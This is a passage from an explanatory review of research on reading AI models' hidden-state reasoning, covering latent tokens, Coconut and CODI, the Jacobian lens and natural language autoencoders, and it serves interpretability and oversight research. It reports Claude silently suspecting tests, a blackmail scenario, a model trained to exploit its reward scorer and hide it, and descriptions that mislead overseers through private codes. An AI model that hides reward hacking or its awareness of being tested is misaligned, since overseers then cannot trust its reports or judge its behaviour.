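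Similar tests on other models have had discouraging results. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, replaced all the latent tokens of a model called Monet with copies of one fixed vector. Its accuracy rose by 0.5% on one benchmark and fell by 1.0% and 0.7% on two others. The researchers also wrote 30 new questions about the parts of the images that the latent tokens should have represented. A model that received only the latent tokens did worse than one that guessed from the text of the questions. With the original images, Monet answered 76.67% correctly.

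*Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) reports that in several settings the start and end markers alone preserved 78% to 100% of the improvement that researchers had credited to latent tokens. A decoder could produce a picture from such latent tokens, but the picture would show little about how the model reached its answer.

Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) found in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* that four such models, including Monet, made little use of their latent tokens. They attributed this to the training data, in which the helpful images were mostly pieces of the original picture and so gave the model little information it didn't already have.

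So they built a task in which an extra picture would help, similar to the objector's example. Each puzzle shows a Tetris-like shape and a rotated copy of it. The model has to apply the same rotation to a third shape and choose the result from four options. The researchers trained a model on 4,000 of these puzzles, with latent tokens that encoded a picture of the rotation, and tested it on 400 more.

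| Latent tokens during the test | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Encoding of the correct picture | 86 |
| The model's own | 33 |
| Encoding of a picture from another puzzle | 30 |
| Random noise | 26 |
| All zeros | 25 |

Guessing would give 25%, and a model trained with meaningless placeholder tokens scored 34%. The model had learned to use a supplied picture of the rotation but could not produce a useful one itself. Its latents were almost identical from puzzle to puzzle, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98, so a decoder could hardly have used them to tell one rotation from another. The models in these experiments had only 3 or 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

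Words have worked better than latents in at least one direct comparison. Li and colleagues took the data used to train Monet and replaced each helpful image with a written description of what it added, such as a closer view of one object. A model trained on these descriptions beat Monet by 4.0% on one benchmark and 4.9% on another. The tasks mostly required finding and inspecting details in pictures, so the comparison doesn't show whether words would also work better for rotating shapes.

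In *CoLT*, Hu, Qin and colleagues (2026) keep the latents but train them so that a second, smaller language model, the decoder, can turn each one into the next step of a written solution. They discard the decoder after training to save time, though an overseer could keep it. Because the decoder learned from written solutions, it might produce a sensible next step even when the latent contained little of it. An overseer would therefore still need to test the decoded steps by intervening on the latents.

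## What has been read from models that reason in hidden states

Coconut and CODI do their intermediate reasoning in continuous thoughts, so no readable text appears between the question and the answer. Researchers have still recovered correct working from these thoughts for most of the arithmetic problems the models solve. They have found it harder to show that the models used this working to reach their answers.

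In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) examined Coconut and CODI versions of two small language models, GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and Llama 3.2 (about a billion). Each version had six continuous thoughts. They tested the models on school arithmetic and two sets of logic puzzles that require following statements like "every dax is a wug" from one made-up category to the next.

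### Stopping the reasoning early

Dilgren and Wiegreffe first tested whether models need their latent thoughts, since unneeded ones are hardly worth translating. They forced the model to answer early by inserting the marker that ends latent mode after zero to five thoughts, then compared this answer with the one it gave after all six. On the logic puzzles, the latent models almost always gave the same answer with no thoughts. Models that reasoned in writing needed between 47% and 98% of their steps before the answer settled. On arithmetic, the latent models needed between 23% and 69% of their thoughts on average.

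The puzzles may not require a search. In one of the two sets, a model can find every answer by always moving to the category with the most onward links, which it can identify by counting how often the puzzle mentions each category. The early answers also fit Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' finding that Coconut on GPT-2 seemed to have its answer from the start and did not explore many paths in parallel.

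Hao and colleagues' controls had already suggested that much of Coconut's success on these puzzles comes from its training. Using a method that Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues introduced in December 2025, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained each model to answer directly, after written reasoning or after continuous thoughts, so that all three ways of answering shared the same training. On the logic puzzles, continuous thoughts changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points compared with answering directly. On arithmetic, they improved the accuracy of CODI on GPT-2 by 5.9 points, but changed that of the other three models by at most 2.4 points.

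The thoughts mattered more in models trained only for latent reasoning. Replacing each thought with its average over many problems lowered these models' accuracy on arithmetic by 6 to 32 points. It made almost no difference on the logic puzzles, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for readable reasoning only in arithmetic.

### Looking for a known solution

In one of the problems, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku. The model has to calculate how long she takes to solve 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The written solution has three steps: 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70.

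GPT-2 trained with Coconut answered correctly. Dilgren and Wiegreffe projected its hidden states onto the vocabulary and kept the ten highest-scoring tokens for each state. There are seven states for six thoughts because the model computes a final state that it does not feed back. The table shows which of the tokens they kept belong to the solution.

| State | Tokens from the solution, with their rank | Role |
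|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (second), 10 (third) | numbers for the first step |
| 2 | 30 (first) | result of the first step |
| 4 | 5 (second), 8 (third) | numbers for the second step |
| 5 | 40 (first) | result of the second step |
| 6 | 30 (second) | first result again |
| 7 | 70 (first) | answer |

The third state is missing because its highest-scoring tokens were of no use, among them an end-of-text marker and the word "whereas".

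The search works backwards from the answer, 70, looking for 30 and 40 in earlier states. It finds 40 in the fifth state and its factors, 5 and 8, in the fourth. It finds 30 in the second state and its factors, 10 and 3, in the first. Every number appears before the result it helps to produce, so the search counts the solution as found. It ignores plus and multiplication signs because they rarely appear in the thoughts.

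For Coconut on GPT-2, the search found a valid solution in 65% of the problems that the model answered correctly. The figure rises to 93% if numbers given in the question do not also have to be found in a thought, in which case Carmen's problem requires only 30, 40 and 70. For the other three models, the figure is 65% to 71% with this allowance but only 8% to 17% without it, because they seldom store the numbers they start from. The search therefore finds mostly intermediate results.

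With ten tokens per state, some matches could be accidental, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also searched each problem's thoughts for five solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. They found at least one of the five only 2% to 8% of the time.

When the models answered wrongly, the search still found a correct solution in 24% to 36% of cases, but a wrong one scored higher. In one problem, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, so she must have started with $60. Coconut's thoughts contained the $40 allowance and then 140, with 60 further down the list. The model had added the allowance to $100 instead of subtracting it, and someone reading the projections could have spotted the mistake.

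A search can fail even when the reasoning is readable. In a problem about how many crabs three people have in total, the written solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76, then adds 46 to get 122. Coconut's thoughts contained 36 and 46 but no 76, apparently because the model added all three numbers at once. The search failed only because the list of solutions didn't include this one.

The method found longer solutions less often. For Coconut on GPT-2, its success rate fell from 99% on two-step problems to 38% on five-step problems, and for CODI on GPT-2 it fell from 85% to 20%. Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute this to the models' limited ability to maintain long chains of reasoning. The longer problems are also the ones where an overseer would most want help.

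### Checking a step by changing the question

An overseer usually has no solution to look for in the hidden states, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method builds one from those states. For each state, it takes the highest-scoring whole number as the result of a step and lists the calculations that could have produced it from numbers in the question and in earlier states. It then changes a number in the question and checks whether the result changes as it would under each calculation.

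In one problem, Ali has won 22 medals, Izzy has won 5 fewer, and together they have a tenth of all the medals awarded. The model has to find the total number awarded. For CODI on Llama, the top number in the third hidden state was 17, which could be 22 − 5 or 5 + 22 − 10.

| Change to the question | 22 − 5 predicts | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | Top number in the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
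| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

Only 22 − 5 fits every time. The method likewise finds 22 + 17 = 39 in the fifth state and 39 × 10 = 390 at the answer.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe made three such checks for each step, on 460 problems whose numbers were all different and all single tokens. Among the problems that Coconut on GPT-2 answered correctly, they found a complete solution for 67% when every step had to pass all three checks, 84% when two were enough, and 93% when one was enough. Requiring only one check is too lenient, since the absurd calculation 5 + 22 − 10 also passes. Verified solutions were up to 62 percentage points less common for wrong answers, so failing to find one could be a sign that the answer is wrong.

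On Llama, Coconut's share of verified solutions was up to 49 points lower than on GPT-2, while CODI's differed by no more than 8. Coconut also relied less on its thoughts on Llama, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that larger models think in less readable ways. With Llama, its answers settled after less than a quarter of the thoughts, and replacing the thoughts with averages lowered its score by 6 points, compared with 26 on GPT-2. Perhaps it did most of the arithmetic while reading the question, a stage the method doesn't examine.

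These checks show that the number in the third state behaves as the result of 22 − 5 should, which is good evidence for the first premise of the argument for translatability, that hidden states have definite content. But the checks change only the question and don't directly alter the hidden states, so they cannot show that the model went on to use the 17. Dilgren and Wiegreffe do not claim that it did.

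Cywiński and colleagues had partly shown this. They studied CODI on Llama with three-step problems and found the two intermediate results in the third and fifth states, the same places as in the medals problem. They then overwrote these states. In the medals problem, this would mean replacing the state that holds 39 with an average of states that hold 38 in other problems, and checking whether the model answers 380. Accuracy fell when the replacement held a different value but not when it held the same one. The model gave the expected new answer more often than before, but still not very often, perhaps because the question still pointed to the old one.

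### Similar patterns in control models

Readable thoughts are weak evidence of how a model reasons if models without latent reasoning show the same patterns. To test whether they do, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, trained two kinds of control. The first, which Hao and colleagues had also used, follows Coconut's training schedule but replaces the continuous thoughts with "pause" tokens, so it has no recurrence. The second is a Coconut model that keeps the recurrence but gets some of its training examples from other stages of the schedule.

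On the logic puzzles, the probability Coconut gave to the correct path rose with each thought, as Hao and colleagues had reported. It also rose in the pause-token model, but in the GPT-2 version of Coconut with the mixed schedule, it started high and fell. On arithmetic, the pause-token model's states contained correct intermediate results more often than CODI's did. In every model, the order of the decoded results quickly stopped matching the order of the written steps as the thoughts went on.

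Aswal and colleagues then removed the thoughts, or the pause tokens, from the models based on GPT-2. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Logic, with thoughts | Logic, without | Arithmetic, with thoughts | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| Coconut, mixed schedule | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |
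| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |

Without their thoughts, the pause-token model lost 5 points on arithmetic and CODI lost 16, although CODI had fewer readable results. Judging by readability would therefore have given the wrong answer about which model relied more on its thoughts. Coconut with the mixed schedule even did better at arithmetic without its thoughts.

Despite the controls, the decoded numbers may still be real intermediate results, because a pause token gives the network an extra position at which to calculate them. The pause-token model's results do show that recurrence is not needed to produce such numbers. For translation, it matters little which part of the design produced a readable 17; an overseer needs to know whether the model's answer depended on that number.

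To measure this dependence, Aswal and colleagues used causal tracing. They ran a model on one problem, ran it again on a partner problem with a different answer, and copied hidden states from the first run into the second. The score is

restoration = 1 − (divergence from the original output after copying) / (divergence before copying)

where the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities for the tokens of its answer. If copying reduces the divergence from 4 to 1, the score is 0.75. A score of 1 means that the copied states fully restored the original output.

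On the logic puzzles, copying the thoughts restored nothing, but copying the states for the question restored much. On arithmetic, copying a single thought restored little, but copying all the thoughts at once restored more than copying anything else, for CODI and both versions of Coconut. In the Llama models, CODI's thoughts again had a large effect on arithmetic, while Coconut's had almost none. This fits the suggestion that Coconut on Llama did much of its computation outside the thoughts.

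Thoughts that a model doesn't need can still influence it. Aswal and colleagues identified the directions in each thought to which the model's training objective was most sensitive. Removing these directions didn't hurt Coconut's performance on the logic puzzles, but strongly amplifying them changed its answers much more often than amplifying random directions did. They conclude that models use their thoughts to varying degrees, and that decoded patterns alone are not enough to establish how a latent model reasons.

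Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*. In models of up to 8 billion parameters, they found that a linear map could turn continuous thoughts into good approximations of the hidden states of a model writing out the same steps. They call the thoughts "faithful" encodings of the reasoning.

The paper's interventions give this only limited support. Removing every thought changed 10.7% of the answers. Transplanting all the thoughts from one problem into another changed 2.5%, whereas transplanting written reasoning changed 95%. Small edits designed to favour the right answer changed 22% to 24%, so the thoughts can affect the model's answers. But a thought can closely resemble a written step and still matter less to the answer than the written step would.

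### Models built to be read

Developers can train a model to have readable thoughts instead of trying to read them after the fact. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained both to answer questions after a series of continuous thoughts and to turn those thoughts back into written steps without seeing the question. Hiding the question is useful because a model that could see it might solve the problem again and write down the new solution. On school arithmetic, a version based on Llama 3.2 was right 42% of the time, compared with 31% for Coconut and 64% for a model that reasoned in writing.

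The evidence that the decoded text is faithful is weak. Zhao and colleagues tested a version of their model that answers questions about pictures. They asked another language model, GPT-4o, to rate from 0 to 1 how well the decoded text agreed with the final answer. The average was about 0.5 for right answers and 0.25 for wrong ones. However, a plausible story could score well whether or not it was true. Claude's account of carrying the one, for example, agreed with its answer of 95 but didn't describe how it had reached that answer.

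Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, applied a stricter test to a different design. They trained an encoder to compress written solutions into eight lists of 512 numbers, and a decoder to turn these lists back into equations or English sentences. Another network then learned to produce eight such lists for a new question. It starts from random noise and refines all eight together over a number of steps, a technique called flow matching. The refined lists are its thought, which it uses along with the question to produce an answer.

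For the test, Ouali and colleagues made 824 pairs of questions that differ in one number. For example, if Ann is 9 and her brother is twice her age, how old will he be in three years? The answer is 21. In the second question Ann is 8, and the answer is 19. They ran each model on the second question, saved its thought, and inserted it while the model was answering the first. An answer of 19 would show that the model followed the inserted thought, and 21 would show that it followed the question. They also read the inserted thoughts, using the decoder for their own model and vocabulary projection for the others. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last two columns cover only the pairs whose intermediate results differ.

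| Model | Answer follows the thought | Same, if the model can solve both questions | Reading shows the twin's values | Reading shows them and answer follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 97.2 | 99.9 | – | – |
| CODI | 31.8 | 68.4 | 24.8 | 16.1 |
| Coconut | 7.3 | 19.2 | 44.7 | 6.4 |
| Flow matching, first stage | 39.7 | 91.4 | 81.0 | 40.5 |
| Flow matching, second stage | 37.3 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 41.8 |

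This is close to a direct test of the fourth premise, that a text found from the state describes what drove the answer. Coconut fails it badly, because its thoughts often displayed the twin's values but the answer seldom followed them. When CODI's answer did follow the thought, the projection showed the twin's values only about 40% of the time, so it often missed what drove the answer.

The flow-matching model did best, but it was the only one with a trained decoder. In about 40% of pairs, its decoded text showed one of the twin's values but the answer differed from the twin's. Ouali and colleagues explain that the thought had usually gone wrong after that value.

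The decoder may also improve on the reasoning it decodes. The final answers in the decoded text were right 62.6% of the time, compared with 59.1% for the model's own answers. Ouali and colleagues note that the decoder can turn an imprecise thought into a well-formed solution. The text then solves the problem more accurately but is possibly a less accurate record of the model's reasoning.

In the second training stage in the table, the model practises on new questions. It learns from its own thoughts that decode to the right answer and from whether it answers correctly. This raised its accuracy from 55.3% to 59.1%, but the model then depended less on the thought that the decoder translates. Among the pairs it could solve, the share of answers that followed the inserted thought fell from 91% to 76%.

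### Models that learned without worked solutions

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models trained on worked solutions to the same kinds of problems they were later tested on, so it is not surprising that their hidden states contain written steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that their success may result from this training. Cywiński and colleagues suspected that a model trained only by reward, with no written examples, might develop representations that vocabulary projection cannot read.

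School arithmetic is also unusually easy to check. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method requires a small set of known operations, and each step must depend on at least one number in the question, so it cannot verify a step that rests entirely on the model's general knowledge or a plan to deceive someone.

Looped models provide a partial test, because their loops are not trained to imitate worked solutions. One such model is Huginn, which Geiping and colleagues built in 2025. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) told it to answer sums such as 2 × 3 + 1 immediately, and tracked the scores of the intermediate result, 6, and the answer, 7, over 16 passes through its core layers.

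If Huginn worked step by step, the intermediate result, 6, should become prominent first and the answer, 7, later. In the 67 suitable problems that Huginn got right, the intermediate result and the answer both rose quickly in the first few turns, and the answer generally ranked higher. In most examples, the two swapped places at around the sixth turn. Lu and colleagues thought the swap might mean that the model was re-evaluating its answer, but left the question open.

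The results depended heavily on the tool. For a state from the last of the four core layers, vocabulary projection gave words like "friendships" and "impulse". Running the same state through Huginn's two final layers before projecting it gave the digits 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2. For the first core layer, the results were reversed, with plain projection giving the digits.

There may also have been little reasoning to find. Huginn solved 19% of these sums. On school word problems, it stayed below 5% without written reasoning, even with 256 turns, and reached about 25% when it wrote out its steps.

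A newer tool, the Jacobian lens, has revealed more. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) estimated how a small change in one hidden state alters a later one, averaged over 1,000 passages of text. It used this average to carry a state forward before projecting it onto the vocabulary. The paper tested the lens on Huginn and on Ouro, which runs its 48 layers four times. When Ouro read a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the lens decoded "Italy" from its hidden states, although the prompt never names the country.

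The lens works only over a short range. It could trace "Italy" to the end of the loop in which it appeared, but not into the next. Ouro is trained to predict a word at the end of every loop, and Wang and Reid argue that each new loop then encodes the content afresh. In Huginn, the lens worked over only about two passes through the core, so they had to fit a series of lenses. Within that range, they could also change the model's output by editing its states. This is causal evidence that the model uses some of the content that can be read, though that content consists of single concepts rather than chains of steps.

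Training on words seems to matter even for models that reason in hidden states. Wang and Reid could redirect something Huginn had computed itself into its output in 98% of cases. But when they inserted a concept from outside, Huginn never named it in 97 attempts. Ouro, which has to predict words at the end of every loop, could name inserted concepts.

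## Training models to describe hidden states in English

Vocabulary projection and the Jacobian lens turn a hidden state into a ranked list of words, but neither can describe it in sentences. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published a method that can, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one language model, the verbalizer, to describe a hidden state in English, and another, the reconstructor, to rebuild the state from the description alone. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input into a code and rebuild the input from that code. Here the code is English, so they call the pair a natural language autoencoder, or NLA.

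If a program can recover a state from a text, the text must contain much of the information in the state. An NLA therefore seems to provide a way to find the text, which the third premise of the argument for translatability requires. It is harder to show that a human can learn what the state represents by reading the text.

### Describing a state and rebuilding it

Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the model under study, the target, which itself stays unchanged.

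1. The researchers run the target on a passage and save one hidden state h, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way up.
2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. At one position in the prompt, h takes the place of a token's embedding. The verbalizer then writes a description z of less than 500 tokens.
3. The reconstructor, which has only the target's layers up to the one that h came from, reads z without seeing h or the passage. A learned formula turns its last hidden state into an estimate ĥ.

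Both models learn from the same error,

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

which is the squared distance between the original state and the rebuilt one. The reconstructor can learn from it by ordinary regression. The verbalizer can't, because the error reaches it only through words it has sampled, so it learns by trial and error. Training makes the descriptions that led to better rebuilding more likely.

The score is again the fraction of variance explained, here 1 − L/V, where V is the error of always guessing the average state.

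Without further training, a copy of the target model writes nonsense as a verbalizer, because it has never been given a hidden state in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave the verbalizer and the reconstructor a "warm start". They cut passages off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" at the cut. One passage about Korean history broke off at "the Annals of the Jos", and Claude's notes mentioned the formal style of the chronicle and the need to complete the word "Joseon". The verbalizer learned to write such notes from the hidden state at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the hidden state from the notes.

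After the warm start, the NLAs typically explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. Training them to reduce the rebuilding error raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models. A penalty for straying from the initial writing style helped keep the text readable. In early runs without a warm start, the text sometimes degenerated into gibberish while the score went up.

These scores suggest that descriptions of hidden states need not be very long. Each state of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, has 3,584 numbers. If the numbers varied independently, explaining 0.70 of their variance could take 3,584 × ½ log₂(1/0.3), or about 3,100 bits. An NLA for this model explained 0.70 with descriptions of at most 150 tokens. Descriptions of that length could carry only about 2,600 bits even if any string of tokens were allowed, and they carry far fewer as prose, so real states must be much more redundant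 than the worst case.

### Evidence that the descriptions carry real content

To find out whether the target uses what the descriptions mention, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited them. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model normally follows with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the state at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", had the reconstructor build a state from each version, and called the difference between the two states Δ. They then changed the real state to

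h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the push. With a strong enough push, "rabbit" disappeared, and the edit succeeded in producing "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Some of the other lines were garbled. When the researchers replaced the real state outright with the one built from the edited text, Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme, although this did work on Claude 3.5 Haiku at a layer known to hold the plan. The text had captured something the rhyme depended on, but in Opus 4.6 the rebuilt state could not simply stand in for the original.

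A push built from a text about mice might just make the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoided this problem. A line of code in the prompt promised a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the hidden state and pushed the state to match, the model gave odd numbers more often than after a random push. However, small details of the prompt changed the model's behaviour, and the result did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

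Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about what would earn a reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue for a weaker reading. The push carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would if told in a prompt that even numbers are penalised. On this reading, the state affects the choice, but it could represent the instructions or be a leaning towards one kind of answer, rather than a belief about reward.

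The descriptions also suggest that Claude suspects it is being tested more often than it says so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as "aware" if any of their descriptions referred to a test. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, this happened in 16% of tests of whether Claude would do damage while coding, though Claude never voiced a suspicion in them. The figure was 26% for a standard coding benchmark and under 1% for real conversations. The rate fell when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. It rose when they pushed the model's states towards those it has when told it is being tested, and fell when they pushed them away.

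Šekrst and Geld accept that some state distinguishes tests from real use. But a state that represented the prompts' artificial style would respond to all these changes as a suspicion of being tested would, and the verbalizer might describe it as a suspicion. The measure can also miss an obvious suspicion. In a test where Claude could resort to blackmail, testing came up less often in the descriptions than in Claude's own writing.

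The most convincing case involved a prediction that researchers could check without the NLA. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one conversation, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before anything in the prompt hinted at it. The researchers suspected the cause was training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose replies had not, and they later found such examples in the training data.

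In another test, an AI auditor investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it does so. Without access to the training data, the auditor identified the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts when it used an NLA, and in less than 3% when it used other tools.

### Invented details

The descriptions contain many confabulations. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer generated the false claim that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about a passage's theme were right, compared with 28% of those about particular people or things and 24% of those about finer details. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

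A false detail in a description can still help the reconstructor rebuild the hidden state. For example, naming the wrong chronicle still indicates that the text is about Korean history. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but deleting a false claim on the right subject hurt it more than deleting an unrelated one. These differences were too noisy to show which individual claims were true. Repetition was a better guide, since claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more often right.

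All these checks concern claims about text that the target model had read, so anyone can compare the claims with the text. Nobody can use the text to check a claim that the model is planning to deceive its user, so the error rates for such claims are unknown.

### A high score for false descriptions

Another experiment tested how accurate descriptions must be to score well. Researchers used Anthropic's published code to train two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B. One had the usual warm start. For the other's warm start, Claude was told to write notes that were related to the passage but false. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether each claim in the NLAs' descriptions was true of the passage.

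| | Usual warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained after warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Variance explained after full training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| True claims after warm start (%) | 21 | 0.08 |
| True claims after full training (%) | 7.6 | 0.7 |

The NLA with the false start reconstructed states almost as well as the ordinary NLA, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Training on reconstruction error also raised the ordinary NLA's score while making its descriptions less truthful.

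One of the two reasons the researchers proposed is that the few true statements may be enough. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude usually quoted the end of the passage correctly, and so did the NLA that learned from its notes. When a passage about fitness training broke off at "exer", the NLA wrongly described it as being about a book but gave the last fragment as "exer". In earlier work, removing the final paragraph of a description, which deals with the last token, ruined the rebuilding, while removing the other two paragraphs barely affected it. An NLA that started from final paragraphs alone still reached 0.67.

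The other possible reason is that the false claims follow a pattern. If a verbalizer tends to write about books when the passage is about fitness, the reconstructor can learn to treat "book" as a sign of fitness. The false words then carry information, but only for a reader who has learned the pattern.

Qwen2.5-7B is small and dated, and the researchers used a fifth as many documents as Anthropic had for the same model. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 produces far more true claims but explains less of the variance (about 0.61). Ranking the two NLAs by variance explained would therefore favor the one that produces fewer true claims.

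Training does remove useless text. When the researchers had Claude end every note with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the verbalizer learned to repeat it, then dropped it within 100 training steps. The call was the same for every state, so it couldn't help to rebuild any of them, but a false sentence can help if it varies with the state.

### Why the score cannot guarantee a true description

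*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that this problem affects every rebuilding score. If a verbalizer swaps "left" and "right" in all its descriptions, and the reconstructor swaps them back before it builds the state, the rebuilt states and their scores don't change. But an overseer reading about the turned L would now believe that its long arm points right. Andreas and colleagues' criterion for translation would reject the swapped descriptions, because it compares the beliefs that a message and an English phrase produce. NLA training includes no such comparison.

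Real NLAs could in principle avoid such codes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for them. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, and the scores fell only slightly, so the exact wording probably does not hide a code. The meaning could still hide one, because a false claim such as "the text is about a book" remains the same claim when it is translated.

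*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested descriptions from a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by changing one claim at a time to a false alternative and measuring how much worse the hidden state was rebuilt. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the original descriptions scored 0.84, but only about 2% of 1,517 changes made a noticeable difference. The 2% is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. In a control, a similar method detected a topic known to be in the state only 28% of the time. Paraphrasing hardly affected the scores, while hiding the content words ruined them, so the score seems to depend more on the gist of a passage than on its details.

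Simple classifiers were also much worse at recovering specific facts from the states than the gist. Many of the details were probably not in the states, and the verbalizer made them up because its notes are supposed to contain details. In these cases, the false claims are not evidence that English lacks words for something in the states.

Dingeto then trained NLAs on artificial stories and market scenes built from templates, so the true content of every state was known. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the verbalizer wrote false words that the reconstructor relied on to rebuild the state. A reconstructor that had not trained with that verbalizer made little use of the false words but still used the true ones. Such codes may be less common in full-sized NLAs. Denamganaï found private conventions in a published NLA for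 Gemma-3-12B but not in one for Qwen2.5-7B.

Denamganaï ran a test similar to the lineup suggested by the verbal overshadowing experiments. For each of almost 200 conversations, a language model wrote a short true account, then made false versions by changing one or two of its claims. A second language model ranked the accounts after reading either the NLA's description of a hidden state or the conversation itself. The score is the share of the possible improvement over having the wrong evidence, so 0% means the evidence didn't help and 100% means a perfect ranking. The second model scored between 92% and 100% with the conversation, but only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma with the description. Descriptions were much better for recognising which conversation a state came from, with scores of 58% to 74% for Qwen.

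The conversation would always be better evidence for the facts it contains. An NLA would be more useful for facts about the model's own processing, and Denamganaï also tested one of these, whether a hint had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Running the model again without the hint showed whether it had. A simple classifier could detect this from the hidden state, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. At least in this test, the verbalizer left out information about the cause of the answer that the state contained and English could easily express.

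### Training the model to be readable

Dingeto's remedy is to change the target. The method, called RECAP, attaches simple linear classifiers to one of the target's layers and trains both to minimise

language-modelling error + w × classifiers' error

where w sets how much the classifiers matter. Each classifier tries to read a fact that the developers have chosen, such as whether a certain word occurred recently, so the target learns to keep that fact easy to read. New verbalizers trained on the artificial stories then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared.

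RECAP worked less well on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. About 44% to 46% of the words the verbalizer reported had actually occurred, compared with about 6% without RECAP. New classifiers detected the chosen words in the hidden states much more reliably, so the verbalizer was still missing information that the states contained. RECAP did not make the states any easier to read for words outside the chosen set.

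Developers would therefore have to decide in advance what they might want to know, and would probably leave out a plan they didn't expect. RECAP also changes the hidden states, so the descriptions apply to the retrained model, and it can't be added later to a model that must stay unchanged. Dingeto found that the chosen content could be readable without affecting behaviour, in which case even a true description of that content would do little to explain why the model acted as it did.

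### Descriptions that could come from the prompt

An overseer may learn nothing about the target model from a true description that it couldn't have learned from the model's prompt. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examines two older methods. Patchscopes inserts a hidden state into a prompt and lets a copy of the model, with no extra training, continue the text. LIT trains a model to answer questions about hidden states, an approach others call an activation oracle.

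Earlier work had tested these methods with questions such as which currency a country uses. Li and colleagues gave the same questions and the original text to a model with no access to the target's hidden states. With Llama 3.1, this model answered 64% of the questions correctly, the same as LIT and well above the 38% for Patchscopes. The questions therefore could not show whether a verbalizer was reading the target's knowledge or using its own.

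To separate the two, Li and colleagues invented people, trained a target model on their biographies, and asked verbalizers about them. In one set of biographies, the facts fitted the stereotypes suggested by the people's names. The researchers shuffled the facts in a second set and made up both the names and the facts in a third. The table shows how often each method gave the right country of origin.

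| Facts about the people | LIT (%) | Patchscopes (%) | Text only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the names | 72 | 17 | 36 |
| Shuffled | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| Made up | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LIT did well only when a guess based on the name was likely to be right. Li and colleagues then reversed the setup, training the verbalizer on the made-up people and having it describe the states of a target model that had not been trained on them. A faithful description of those states would have scored zero, but the verbalizers drew on their own knowledge and gave the "right" answers between 12% and 50% of the time, depending on the method and the question.

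Asking a question about a hidden state creates a further risk, because the question suggests what to invent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles to answer such questions and found that rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by 10%. One oracle, asked about a refusal to help bypass electronic locks, made up a story about memorable brand names. An NLA receives no question, so it has no such cue.

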